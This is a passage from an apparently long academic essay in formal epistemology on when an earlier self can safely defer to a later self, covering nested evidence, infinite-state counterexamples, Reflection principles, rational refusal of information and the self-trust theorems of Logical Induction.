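In w2, for example, she thinks w2 and w3 equally likely. Her evening self would take the bet and win 9 in w2 but decline it in w3, so waiting is worth 4.5, while accepting the bet now is worth 1.5.

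The last column differs from the first because "whatever my current evidence recommends" means accepting in w1 and w2 but declining in w3. In w1 she would accept, but she values accepting at only 2 because she can't rule out w3, where she would lose 6 by accepting. She values following her evidence at 4 because she knows that in w3 her evidence would support declining.

Dorst and colleagues define deference in terms of the option she would take now. Value compares the expert's choice with single options, using probabilities that they stress are fixed and known, unlike "your opinions, whatever they are". On this definition, the noon self defers to the evening self in every state, not just on this bet. Geanakoplos's theorem applies to any choice among fixed options because the evening self's evidence is nested and always lies within what the noon self leaves open.

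The morning self, by contrast, is choosing which of two people should decide, and she has to consider what each would do in every state. She can therefore have good reason to appoint the noon self, even though the noon self would rather pass the decision on.

Leaving the decision to the evening self pays 0 in w1, 9 in w2 and 0 in w3, so it counts as a fixed option. If the noon self is allowed to choose it, she will, because she prefers it in w1 and w2 and it makes no difference in w3. Her expected payoff, as seen from the morning, then drops from 4 to 3. Adding an option can't lower the expected payoff of someone with partitional evidence, because she picks the best option in each cell. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that the noon self does as well as the best single option on the list, which is now leaving the decision to the evening self, with an expected payoff of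 3.

Someone could charge her for changing her mind. Suppose the evening self will decide unless she arranges otherwise. In the morning she would pay ½ to have the noon self decide, if she didn't foresee any further offer. At noon, in w1 or w2, she would pay another ½ to hand the decision back to the evening self. In w3 she pays only the first fee. In every state, she ends up with the evening self's payoff minus what she has paid.

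### Leaving a record of what she would have done

The noon self can avoid this if she notices how she is inclined to bet. In w1, she could reason that she would decline in w3, so the state must be w1 or w2. The bet is then worth 6 to her and waiting is worth only 4.5, so she should accept immediately. In w2, she would learn that the state is w2, and accepting and waiting would both be worth 9.

The evening self can also use this information. Suppose the noon self writes down what she would have done, and the evening self updates on the note. In w1, the evening self has ruled out w2, and the noon self wrote "accept", so the evening self can rule out w3 as well. She accepts the bet, and her expected payoff rises from 3 to 4.

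This works for any decision with finitely many states and fixed options, as long as the evening self's evidence is factive, positively introspective and nested. The possible notes divide the states into cells, one for each option the noon self might have taken. Adding the note to the evening self's evidence keeps all three properties and makes her better informed than someone who has only the note. That person's evidence is partitional, so by Geanakoplos's theorem the evening self does at least as well as that person. Someone who has only the note could follow it and match the noon self's payoff, so with the note, the evening self never does worse than the noon self in expectation.

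A better informed self can therefore do worse than a less informed one only if she doesn't know what the less informed self would have done. When a person has nested evidence at both times, she should have a record of the decision she would have made at noon, even if the record doesn't explain it, because remembering the facts she knew then isn't enough.

### What the model means for the dispute over nesting

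Weatherson thinks his results arguably help Das and Williamson against philosophers who infer that evidence must be nested because evidence is always valuable, but he doesn't develop the point. The three-state model does count against one version of that inference, which assumes that extra evidence can never make a rational person's decisions worse in expectation. Nesting doesn't guarantee this, since both selves in the model have nested evidence. Requiring partitions would guarantee it, but would also bring back negative introspection, which Dorst rejects as firmly as Das does.

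The model weakens Dorst's own argument much less, because that argument is about whether a person should follow her evidence when she could ignore it. In the model she should, since ignoring the evidence is worth 2 and following either body of evidence is worth more.

### Losing at every point on a line

If there are infinitely many states, even the comparison with the earlier self can fail. In Weatherson's example, a point lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and every position is equally likely. If the point is at x, the later self learns only that it is at x or further to the right. Her evidence is factive, and it is positively introspective and nested because moving the lower bound to the right only removes positions.

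For each number z from 0 to 1, there is an option that pays z if the point is to the right of z, and loses 1 otherwise. (The published definition has these two payoffs the wrong way round. As printed, the option for z = 1 would pay 1 wherever the point was, and both selves would take it.) The earlier self values option z at

z(1 − z) − z = −z²

so she picks option 0, which pays exactly 0.

Suppose the later self learns that the point is at x or beyond. Options below x pay less than x for certain. Option x pays x unless the point is exactly at x, which has probability zero on her evidence, so she values it at x. An option z above x has a positive chance of losing 1, and its value is (x − z²)/(1 − x), which is less than x. So she picks option x. But she received this evidence because the point is exactly at x, so she loses 1, and the same happens wherever the point is.

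This can't happen with finitely many states of positive probability, because her evidence then gives the actual state some probability. Suppose the point has 100 equally likely positions, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, with an option for each position and for 0. If she learns that the point is at 0.40 or beyond, option 0.40 has a 1 in 61 chance of losing. Option 0.39 pays a cent less but is certain to pay, so she prefers it. At every position she picks the option just below her lower bound, and she wins 0.495 on average. With more positions the average approaches ½, but on the continuous line she always loses 1.

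Weatherson leaves open whether deferring would be safe if no option's payoff could jump. For the evidence in his example, the answer is yes, provided the payoffs are also bounded. Let T(x) be the most that any single option can contribute to the expected payoff from positions at or beyond x, and let S be the option the later self picks at x. Over a short step h,

T(x) − T(x + h) ≤ ∫ S(y) dy, integrating from x to x + h.

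This holds because S attains T(x) and can't contribute more than T(x + h) from the positions beyond x + h. If S is continuous, its average payoff over a very short step is close to its payoff at x, which is what the later self receives. So as x increases, T falls at a rate no greater than the later self's payoff at x. Between 0 and 1, T falls from the earlier self's best expected payoff to zero, so the later self's average payoff is at least as high as the earlier self's best. In Weatherson's example, S pays x just to the right of x but −1 at x itself, so the payoff over a short step isn't close to the payoff at x and the argument fails. Whether continuity is enough for other kinds of nested evidence remains open.

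### A coin that keeps landing heads

With finitely many states, Total Trust and Value are equivalent. Weatherson uses two coin examples to argue that neither implies the other when there are infinitely many states.

In the one he calls Coin, someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails. If this takes n flips, the later self learns that it took at least n. Option i pays 2^i if there are more than i flips, and otherwise nothing. The chance of more than i flips is 1/2^i, so the earlier self values every option at 1. (Weatherson gives the figure as ½, but nothing depends on the difference.)

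Suppose there were exactly n flips, but the later self learns only that there were at least n. Given what she knows, option n has an even chance of paying 2^n, so she values it at 2^(n−1). No option is worth more to her, so she may pick option n, which pays nothing because there were exactly n flips. If she does this in every state, she always gets 0, and Value fails.

Her choice depends on how she breaks a tie. After n flips, where n is at least 2, she values options n and n − 1 equally at 2^(n−1), and option n − 1 is certain to pay. If she always chose option n − 1, her expected payoff would be infinite. The tie disappears if option i instead gains 2^(i+1) − 2 when there are more than i flips, pays nothing when there are exactly i, and loses 2^(i+1) − 2 when there are fewer. After n flips, she then values option n at 2^n − 1, which is one more than the certain payoff from option n − 1,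 and she expects to lose on any option above n. She now strictly prefers option n and still always gets 0, while her earlier self could have taken option 1, with an expected payoff of 1.

Total Trust still holds in Coin. Take any quantity with a finite expected value and any threshold t, and group the numbers of flips at which the later self's estimate is at least t into runs of consecutive numbers. Suppose one run goes from 3 to 5. Her estimate after three flips is an average of the quantity's expected value within the run and its expected value given six or more flips. This average is at least t, but the expected value given six or more flips is below t because the run ends at 5, so the expected value within the run must be above t. If a run never ends, the expected value within it is her estimate at its start, which is at least t. The quantity's expected value is therefore at least t in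 every run, and so over all the runs together.

The proof that Total Trust implies Value in the finite case relies on there being a state where, by the later self's estimate, the best option beats her own choice by the largest margin. Coin has no such state, because her own choice always yields 0 and her estimate of the best option's value keeps rising with the number of flips.

The problem also appears when the earlier self amends her plan one step at a time, as in the finite case. With the second set of payoffs, she starts by planning to take option 1 whatever happens, which is worth 1. Switching to option 2 if there are at least two flips raises this to 1.5, and switching again to option 3 if there are at least three raises it to 1.75. Each further amendment also raises the plan's value, which approaches 2, but a plan that includes all the amendments is worth 0. *Satan, Saint Peter and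 Saint Petersburg* uses the term "discontinuity at infinity" for this kind of pattern, where a series of choices, each apparently reasonable, converges on one that is much worse than the series suggests.

Weatherson also leaves open whether Geanakoplos's result holds with countably many states (states that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). Coin has countably many states and nested evidence, so the result fails if payoffs can be arbitrarily large. If all payoffs lie within fixed limits, deferring is safe. The proof uses finitely many states whose total probability is close to 1. The earlier self starts with her best single option and amends her plan only for the bodies of evidence received in those states, from the largest to the smallest. As in the finite proof, nesting ensures that no amendment lowers the expected payoff. In the chosen states, the finished plan matches what the later self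 will do. As more states are included, the probability of the rest approaches zero and, because payoffs are bounded, so does their effect on the expected payoff. The later self therefore does at least as well as the best single option.

This argument doesn't apply to the example of the point on a line, because any finite set of positions on the line has probability zero. In Coin, the remaining states never become negligible, because all the money from the amended plan comes from them.

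### An event with probability zero

Weatherson's other coin example, Bentham, reverses the evidence. If the coin first lands tails on flip n, the later self learns that the first tails came on or before flip n. If the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero, she learns nothing and keeps the earlier self's probabilities.

Value holds in this example for finitely many options with bounded payoffs. To test Total Trust, Weatherson considers a quantity that is 1 − 1/2^n if there are n flips, and 0 if the coin never lands tails. If there are n flips, the later self estimates it at ⅔ − 1/(3 × 2^n), which is always below ⅔. Her estimate reaches ⅔ only if the coin never lands tails. So supposing her estimate is at least ⅔, the quantity is 0, and Total Trust appears to fail.

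But the supposition has probability zero, and on the usual definition, probabilities conditional on such an event are undefined. Dorst and colleagues say that their principles apply only where the conditional probabilities are well defined. Geanakoplos also leaves undefined conditional probabilities aside, though he mentions that a more sophisticated theory could define them. Under Dorst and colleagues' restriction, Total Trust doesn't apply in this case, so Bentham isn't a counterexample. Bentham is a counterexample if one allows conditioning on events with probability zero, as some theories of probability do.

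In the finite proof that Value implies Total Trust, the later self chooses between a quantity and a sure payment just under the threshold t. The proof also works for bounded quantities with any number of states, as long as the supposition has positive probability and the earlier self's probabilities behave normally in the limit. The only new difficulty is that the later self's estimates might come arbitrarily close to t from below, so she may sometimes take the quantity when her estimate is slightly under t. But as the payment approaches t, the probability of these extra cases shrinks to zero, so for some payment they are too improbable to change the result of the comparison.

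### Whether infinite cases matter to finite people

Weatherson thinks it is too quick to dismiss all of these examples because people are finite. Even in finite models, people have superhuman powers of calculation, so the question is which idealization is better. Nobody would insist on modelling someone thinking about a circle as thinking about a polygon with a huge number of sides. Similarly, it may be more accurate to say that a scientist treats a quantity as normally distributed than to attribute some exact finite approximation to her.

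Another of Weatherson's examples concerns a person who reflects each of two experts, although they may disagree. Snow Zhang proved that if the experts' credences can take only finitely many values, she can't always end up strictly between them when they disagree. In Weatherson's infinite model, she does. The experts give their credences that the sum of three independent, normally distributed quantities is positive. A coin flip that the person hasn't seen determines which expert knows the first quantity and which knows the sum of the first two. When she hears their credences, she can't be certain who knows more, so she settles somewhere between them, usually closer to the more opinionated one. With finitely many values, some credences could come only from the better informed expert, and she would adopt any of those she heard. Both experts know exactly what their evidence is, so finite and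 infinite models can differ even when introspection is perfect.

Khan, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *On comparisons of information structures with infinite states*, report that the equivalence in Blackwell's theorem between greater informativeness and sufficiency is also known to hold with infinitely many states, although important gaps remain in the rest of the theory for that case.

Weatherson is less attached to the examples that threaten deference. They use payoffs that jump or have no upper limit, and he sees little use for such models, even as idealizations. He thinks this is a stronger reason to set the examples aside than the fact that they are infinite.

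Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, are more reluctant to set such cases aside. They call a ban on infinitely many options or unbounded utilities a "craven line of retreat", to be used only as a last resort. In one of their puzzles, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She wants as much apple as possible, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. Whatever else she takes, one more piece makes her better off, so she takes them all and is expelled. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve can't bind herself to a plan, and her present choice doesn't influence her later ones, she may come to ruin without ever being irrational, punished instead for her inability to bind herself. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects the principle behind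 this defence, that a decision rule isn't at fault if the only people it leads to disaster are those who can't bind themselves.

The earlier self doesn't need to settle that dispute before deciding whether to defer. Unlike Eve, she can bind herself by making the decision now. She should do so in Coin and in the point-on-a-line example, even if her later self would choose rationally in every state.

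These cases are also unlike most decisions that people put off. Payoffs that jump are common, since a bid a cent too low or an application a minute late can lose everything. But the later self on the line loses at every position only because there is an option for every possible position and her lower bound is always exactly right. An auction that accepts bids only in whole cents has finitely many possible bids below any given limit. If the bidder's evidence is nested and also distinguishes only finitely many states, Geanakoplos's theorem applies, and she can safely leave the bid to her later self.

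## What else must hold between now and later

Nested evidence makes a later self safe to follow only if she still has the evidence she had before and conditionalizes on what she has learned since. People forget things, drink too much and misjudge statistics, so an earlier self often has reason to doubt that her later self will meet both conditions. These doubts have little to do with introspection, but they can make deferring unsafe even when the later self's evidence forms a partition.

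### Drugs, forgetting and van Fraassen's bets

Bas van Fraassen introduced Reflection in 1984, in a form that concerns one proposition at a time. On the supposition that your later credence in A will be r, your credence in A should be r:

π(A | P(A) = r) = r

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sets out the bets used to defend this principle and collects cases where it seems to give bad advice.

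In one of these cases, from David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 0.99 confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that her host has put LSQ in her drink. Her present credence that she can fly is 0.01, and she thinks the drug doesn't affect whether she can. A bookmaker can offer her three bets, each of which she will consider fair when it is offered.

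| | Drug, can fly | Drug, can't fly | No drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet now that she can't fly, void without the drug | −0.99 | +0.01 | 0 |
| Bet now that the drink contains the drug | +0.49 | +0.49 | −0.49 |
| Later bet that she can fly, offered only if the drug has worked | +0.01 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Total | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.49 |

To obey Reflection, she would have to be 0.99 confident that she can fly, supposing she has taken LSQ. But taking LSQ is no evidence that anyone can fly.

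Reflection fails in both the ozone example and the drug example, but only in the ozone example is deferring safe for every choice among fixed options. In the drug example, suppose a 50-cent ticket pays $1 if she can fly. She should decline it now, but her later self will buy it if she has taken the drug, so she expects to lose 24.5 cents by waiting.

Forgetting can also make a later credence a bad guide, even if the person stays rational. In William Talbott's example, someone is eating spaghetti and knows that she will later forget what she ate. She has spaghetti one night in ten, so her later credence that she had it tonight will be 0.1. That credence will be reasonable then, but she shouldn't adopt it while she is eating. She should now be willing to buy a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if she had spaghetti tonight, though her later self would turn it down.

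Frank Arntzenius describes someone who loses evidence while keeping her memories. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether she travels to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the journey with memories of mountains. She goes through the mountains and remembers them correctly. On the way she is certain of her route, but when she arrives, her credence that she came through the mountains falls to ½, because she would have the same memories if she had come by sea.

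Spohn (2023) accepts the later self as an expert only when she is better informed, which fatigue, brainwashing and prejudice, among other things, can prevent. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, amends Reflection to deal with lost information. If you completely trust how an adviser responds to evidence, you should believe what you expect she would believe if she also had your extra evidence. The later self in Talbott's case would be certain of the spaghetti if she regained what she knew at dinner. The amendment doesn't make it safe to follow someone on LSQ, because her response to evidence has gone wrong.

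### Correcting for expected distortion

Briggs restricts Reflection to people who are certain that they will conditionalize and that their evidence will be true. If the possible bodies of evidence also form a partition and the earlier self knows her own present conditional credences, the restricted principle follows from the probability axioms. The later self will have credence r in A exactly when she learns a cell B for which π(A | B) = r. Supposing that her credence will be r therefore amounts to supposing that one of these cells is actual. Since π(A | B) = r for each of them, the earlier self's credence in A on that supposition is also r.

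Van Fraassen argued that anyone committed to conditionalization is also committed to Reflection. In *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, Weisberg (2007) denies this, because conditionalization concerns what a person does, while Reflection concerns what she expects of herself. His derivation of Reflection requires her to be certain that she will conditionalize and to know her own credences perfectly, both now and later. He considers these poor assumptions about introspection.

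Reflection can fail even for someone who updates perfectly, if she is wrong about her present credences. Suppose a person's credence in rain, given that the barometer falls, is 0.8, but she mistakenly thinks it is 0.6. She is certain that she will conditionalize, so she expects to have a credence of 0.6 in rain if and only if the barometer falls. Her credence in rain, given that her later credence will be 0.6, is therefore 0.8 rather than the 0.6 that Reflection requires.

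The ozone scientists may be certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence, but their evidence isn't partitional, so the derivation doesn't apply to them either. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves more generally that one can represent a shift from earlier probabilities to a set of possible later ones as conditioning in some suitable model if and only if a general form of Reflection relates the two.

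For people who don't meet these conditions, Briggs offers a principle called *Distorted Reflection*, which subtracts the error that the earlier self expects:

π(A | P(A) = r) = r − D_r

D_r = Σ [r − π(A | W)] · π(W | P(A) = r), summing over W

Each W consists of a body of evidence the later self might receive and the fact that her credence in A is r. The term in square brackets is r minus the credence that the earlier self thinks W supports. D_r is the average of these differences.

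Briggs applies the formula to an example from Patrick Maher. Persi is a magician who will tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% confident that he knows; if he doesn't, he will guess. He is so persuasive that you will become certain of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, the probability of heads is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. So D_1 is 0.05, and your credence in heads, supposing you will be certain of it, should be 0.95.

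You would get the same answer if Persi spoke faster when guessing and you didn't account for his speed. One in ten of his reports of heads would then be fast and support a credence of only ½, while the other nine would support certainty. The expected excess is again 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

Even if you know the size of the distortion, you can lose by deferring to your later self, but you can work out when this will happen. Suppose you can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. Deferring is safe at any price from 5 to 95 cents. At 60 cents, for example, you should decline the ticket now, but you expect to gain 17.5 cents by hearing Persi and then deciding. At 97 cents you expect to lose a cent by deferring, because you will buy the ticket whenever he reports heads, although heads then has only a 95% chance. You also lose by deferring if the price is below 5 cents, because you will turn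 the ticket down after a report of tails, although heads still has a 5% chance.

Distorted Reflection can't be false, since Briggs's proof shows that D_r equals r minus the left-hand side of the principle. Like Bayes's theorem, it is useful for working out a probability from parts that are easier to estimate. But D_r is a poor measure of how dangerous it is to defer. For the ozone scientists, D_r is ½ when r is ½, ten times as large as in Persi's case, although it is the scientists, not Persi, who can safely defer.

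Briggs's *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (2009) also explains why van Fraassen's bets don't show that the earlier self is irrational. Briggs tests a set of bets by asking how it would turn out in every possible state, including states where the person would not have made those bets. If the person's credences are incoherent, the set loses in every state. The person who might have taken LSQ passes this test. If the drink is harmless, she makes only the first two bets, and those would have won her 50 cents in a state where she had taken the drug and couldn't fly. Briggs calls her condition self-doubt and considers it perfectly proper in someone who has reason to expect trouble.

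### When to refuse free evidence

A person can have such doubts without expecting drugs or memory loss. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, considers Ann, who can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin or decline to bet. A bet on either side wins $1 if she is right and loses $2 if she is wrong. She can see the first toss before she chooses.

Ann knows that the tosses are independent, but she gives some probability ε to committing the gambler's fallacy if she looks. In that case, she will become 0.9 confident that the next toss will land the opposite way from the one she sees, and she will take a bet that her present self values at −50 cents. If she doesn't commit the fallacy, she will decline to bet. Looking is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars to her, or −5 cents if ε is 10%. Declining without looking is worth 0, so she should refuse to look.

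The first toss couldn't have helped Ann, but Neth's other example involves useful evidence. The coin now has an unknown bias, and Ann thinks that whichever side comes up first has a ⅔ chance of coming up again. She can decline, make a small bet that gains or loses $1, or make a large bet that gains $2 or loses $10. If she conditionalizes, she will make a small bet on the side she has just seen, which is worth 33 cents. If she overreacts and becomes 0.95 confident in that side, she will make the large bet, which her present self values at −$2. (Neth uses 0.9, but at that credence the two bets are exactly tied. The other figures are the same either way.) The value of looking is

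(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε

This is 10 cents if ε is 10% and −13 cents if ε is 20%. It reaches zero when ε is 1/7.

In both examples, Ann will know exactly what she has seen, so her evidence is partitional. Good's proof fails because it requires her to be certain beforehand that she will conditionalize. Neth argues that she can be rational without this certainty. Whether she will conditionalize is an empirical question. A stroke might prevent it, and psychologists have found that people regularly fail to do it. Ann would be right to have doubts even if she conditionalizes every time.

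Any positive ε makes deferring unsafe for some choice. Suppose that after learning E, Ann should have credence r in a proposition, but might have a higher credence q. She is then offered a bet on the proposition. The bet is void unless E is true, and it breaks even at a credence between r and q. She will accept it only if she overreacts, and her present self expects it to lose. If her credence might instead be too low, a bet against the proposition has the same effect.

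Neth's proof assumes that, given what Ann has learned, her errors are unrelated to which option is best. Without that assumption the theorem would be false. The later self that Dorst and colleagues describe has credence 0.9 or 0.8 in the true state. She doesn't conditionalize, since she has ruled nothing out, but her departures from conditionalizing favour the truth and she is safe to follow. Neth also proves that when errors don't favour the truth, doubts about updating can never increase the value of information.

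The theorem removes the guarantee that looking is safe, but it doesn't create a presumption against looking. In the biased coin example, Ann should still look unless she thinks she is quite likely to overreact. In Neth's everyday cases, overreaction is likely. Someone who grades a paper without seeing the student's name avoids giving too much weight to the student's last grade, and an investor who doesn't check her portfolio every day avoids trading on small fluctuations. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, adds that doubts of this sort can lead someone to make a series of choices that together guarantee a loss, but agrees with Briggs that such a loss doesn't always show irrationality.

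### Overreacting and underreacting

Some errors are much safer than others. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, compares two kinds of mistake using a project that gains 20 if it succeeds and loses 30 if it fails. The project is worth starting only at a credence in success above 0.6, so the earlier self, whose credence is ½, should decline.

Suppose a test will either show that the project is sure to fail or raise the correct credence in success to 9/16. Neither result justifies starting the project. But a later self who overreacts to the good result, and raises its credence to 5/8, will start it. The good result has probability 8/9, so the earlier self expects to lose 5/3 by deferring. With other stakes, the expected loss could be arbitrarily large.

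If the later self underreacts, her credences lie between the earlier self's and the correct ones. On bets about the project itself, her choices are then never worse than the earlier self's, a result Whitmeyer credits to Stephen Morris, Hyun Song Shin and Luca Braghieri. To see why, suppose she abandons the option the earlier self liked best. The new option's expected advantage over the old one changes at a constant rate along the line from the earlier credences to the correct ones. That advantage is zero or negative at the earlier credences and zero or positive at hers, so it can't be negative at the correct credences, which lie further along the line.

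This is consistent with Neth's theorem, even though an underreacting self doesn't conditionalize, because Neth's bets can depend on the evidence as well as on the hypothesis. Suppose a good test result should raise credence in success from ½ to ¾, but the later self moves only to ⅝. She is offered a bet that gains 2 if the project fails, loses 1 if it succeeds, and is void unless the result is good. After a good result she values the bet at ⅛ and accepts, but at the correct credence of ¾ it is worth −¼. The earlier self can safely defer to her on the project, but not on bets that apply only after certain test results.

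A later self who underreacts can also be worse off with more information, even on the project itself. Suppose she always moves halfway from ½ to the correct credence. The table compares two tests, the finer of which is strictly more informative.

| Test | Correct credences in success | Later self's credences | When she starts the project | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | never | 0 |
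| Coarse | 0 or 3/4 | 1/4 or 5/8 | after the good result | 5 |
| Fine | 0, 5/8 or 7/8, equally likely | 1/4, 9/16 or 11/16 | after the best result only | about 4.58 |

Someone who conditionalized would expect 5 from either test. The finer test splits the coarse test's good result into two, and the weaker one no longer raises the underreacting self's credence above 0.6. As with Weatherson's noon and evening selves, deferring is better than deciding now, but the earlier self should prefer that her later self learn less.

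Whitmeyer considers updating rules that systematically distort beliefs, meaning that the later self's credences depend only on the ones she would have had by conditionalizing. Among these rules, conditionalization is the only one under which more information never hurts in any decision about the hypotheses and strictly more information sometimes helps.

If strictly more information need not ever help, what else must hold depends on the number of hypotheses. With two, the later self can also avoid extreme credences. For example, a doctor might conditionalize normally but never let her credence in a diagnosis go above 0.9 or below 0.1. She acts like someone who conditionalizes but has ruled out every treatment that is best only at more extreme credences. More tests never harm her, although a test that moves the correct credence from 0.92 to 0.97 does not help her.

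With three or more hypotheses, even this exception disappears. If the distortion is continuous, more information is always harmless only if the later self either conditionalizes or holds the same beliefs whatever she learns. Whitmeyer proves that if the rule distorts one set of credences, it must map all nearby sets to the same credences. With two hypotheses, the possible credences form a line, so a single point such as 0.9 can separate the credences the rule distorts from those it leaves alone. With three or more, the space of credences has more dimensions and a single point can't divide it, so the distortion spreads to all non-extreme credences.

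These results don't cover rules under which the distortion depends on the whole test. Whitmeyer constructs such a rule, which limits extreme credences less strictly as the test becomes more informative. Under that rule, more information never hurts and sometimes helps. If only one decision matters, many other distortions are harmless too, as long as the later self behaves almost everywhere like someone who conditionalizes but ignores some of her options.

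### Possibilities nobody has raised

So far, the earlier self has known what might happen, even when she couldn't tell which possibility was actual. In *The Value of Information Under Unawareness* (2015), the economist Spyros Galanis studies people who have never thought of some possibilities. They assign correct probabilities to everything they are aware of and understand their options and payoffs. More information can still lead them to worse decisions, because what they are aware of can itself reveal something about the world, and they don't use that information consistently.

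The example without nesting can illustrate the danger. Suppose a venture fails if a rival holds a patent or a regulator orders a recall, and at most one of these can happen. An investor's advisers mention a risk only to tell her they have ruled it out, and she never thinks of a risk that nobody mentions. She knows that 3/7 of such ventures succeed, and that the proportion rises to 3/5 when either one of the risks is ruled out. Investing gains her 1 if the venture succeeds and loses her 1 if it fails.

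Before hearing from her advisers, she should decline to invest. If there is a patent, they tell her that there will be no recall, so she becomes 3/5 confident of success and invests. If there will be a recall, they tell her that there is no patent, and she likewise invests. She also invests if they rule out both. She therefore always invests, with an expected payoff of −1/7.

The buyer in Rubinstein's sales trick could protect herself by asking what the seller would have told her in other circumstances. The investor can't ask why nobody has mentioned patents if she hasn't thought of patents. Her earlier self can't leave her a note about them either, or work out that deferring has a negative expected payoff. At most, she can suspect that her advisers are leaving something out.

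### When looking is itself news

Good's argument also requires the states to be suitably independent of the choice to look. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a case in which looking doesn't affect the payoffs but is evidence about them. You can take a black box or a white box, and you may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes. If she expected you to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one; otherwise, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. You think the two predictions are equally likely.

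If you don't look, you will take the white box, which is worth $1 by your present credences. If you do look, you will become confident that she expected it and take the black box, which is worth 50 cents by your present credences. These figures assume causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would cause. In a simpler case, without a predictor, someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography may not want to learn who the murderer is before choosing, because knowing would spoil the novel.

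### Trusting later calculations

Conditionalizing also requires logical omniscience, which means being certain of everything one's evidence entails. Nobody meets this standard, and people often put off decisions to finish a calculation. But the Self-Trust theorem, a relative of Simple Trust, holds without omniscience.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) proves that a form of deference to one's future self holds for an algorithm that revises its probabilities for mathematical sentences day by day as it finds more proofs. The paper treats these probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This resembles immunity to Dutch books, except that the bookmaker has limited computing power.

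The theorem concerns the probabilities on day n and on some later day f(n). Take a sentence φ and a threshold p. Let I be 0 if the later probability of φ is at most p, 1 if it is at least p + δ for some small margin δ, and proportionally in between otherwise. Let T be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. If E_n stands for the algorithm's estimate on day n, then

E_n(T · I) ≳ p · E_n(I)

The symbol ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n increases. The sentence, threshold and margin can change from day to day, as long as an efficient procedure generates them.

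If E_n(I) doesn't shrink towards zero, dividing both sides by it gives Simple Trust with a gradual threshold. This means that the present probability of φ, given that its later probability will exceed p, is at least about p.

The threshold has to be gradual because of self-referential sentences. One such sentence is equivalent to "the probability of this sentence on day m is below ½." If we suppose that its probability on day m is at least ½, the sentence is false, so we should give it probability 0. Simple Trust with a sharp threshold would require at least ½. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the algorithm's probabilities for such sentences converge to ½, where tiny differences decide whether the sentence is true. The gradual threshold gives little weight to later probabilities that are barely above ½.

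Self-Trust concerns single sentences, and the three-state counterexample to Dorst's conjecture showed that trust in propositions is not enough for Value. But Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a related theorem about quantities with bounded values. If X is such a quantity and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the later probabilities, then today's estimate of X · w is approximately today's estimate of Est(X) · w, where Est(X) is the later estimate of X.

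An approximate form of Value follows from this. Suppose there are finitely many options with bounded payoffs, and the later reasoner divides its stake among those whose estimated payoffs are within a small amount ε of the best, in shares that vary continuously with the later probabilities. If we apply the theorem to each option and add the results, we find that today's estimate of the later choice's payoff is approximately today's estimate of an average of the later estimates, weighted by those shares. That average is within ε of the highest later estimate, so it is at most ε below the later estimate for any given option. Today's estimate of that later estimate is approximately today's estimate of the option's payoff. Eventually, then, the payoff expected today from deferring is at most about ε below the payoff expected today from any given option.

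The theorems guarantee that the approximation eventually becomes good, but not by any particular day. Before then, the algorithm may have badly mistaken expectations about its own later probabilities, so someone with one important decision to make can't rely on a result about the limit. The theorems also assume that the same algorithm keeps running undisturbed, so they don't cover a reasoner that loses its records or starts to miscalculate, as people do when they forget or take drugs.
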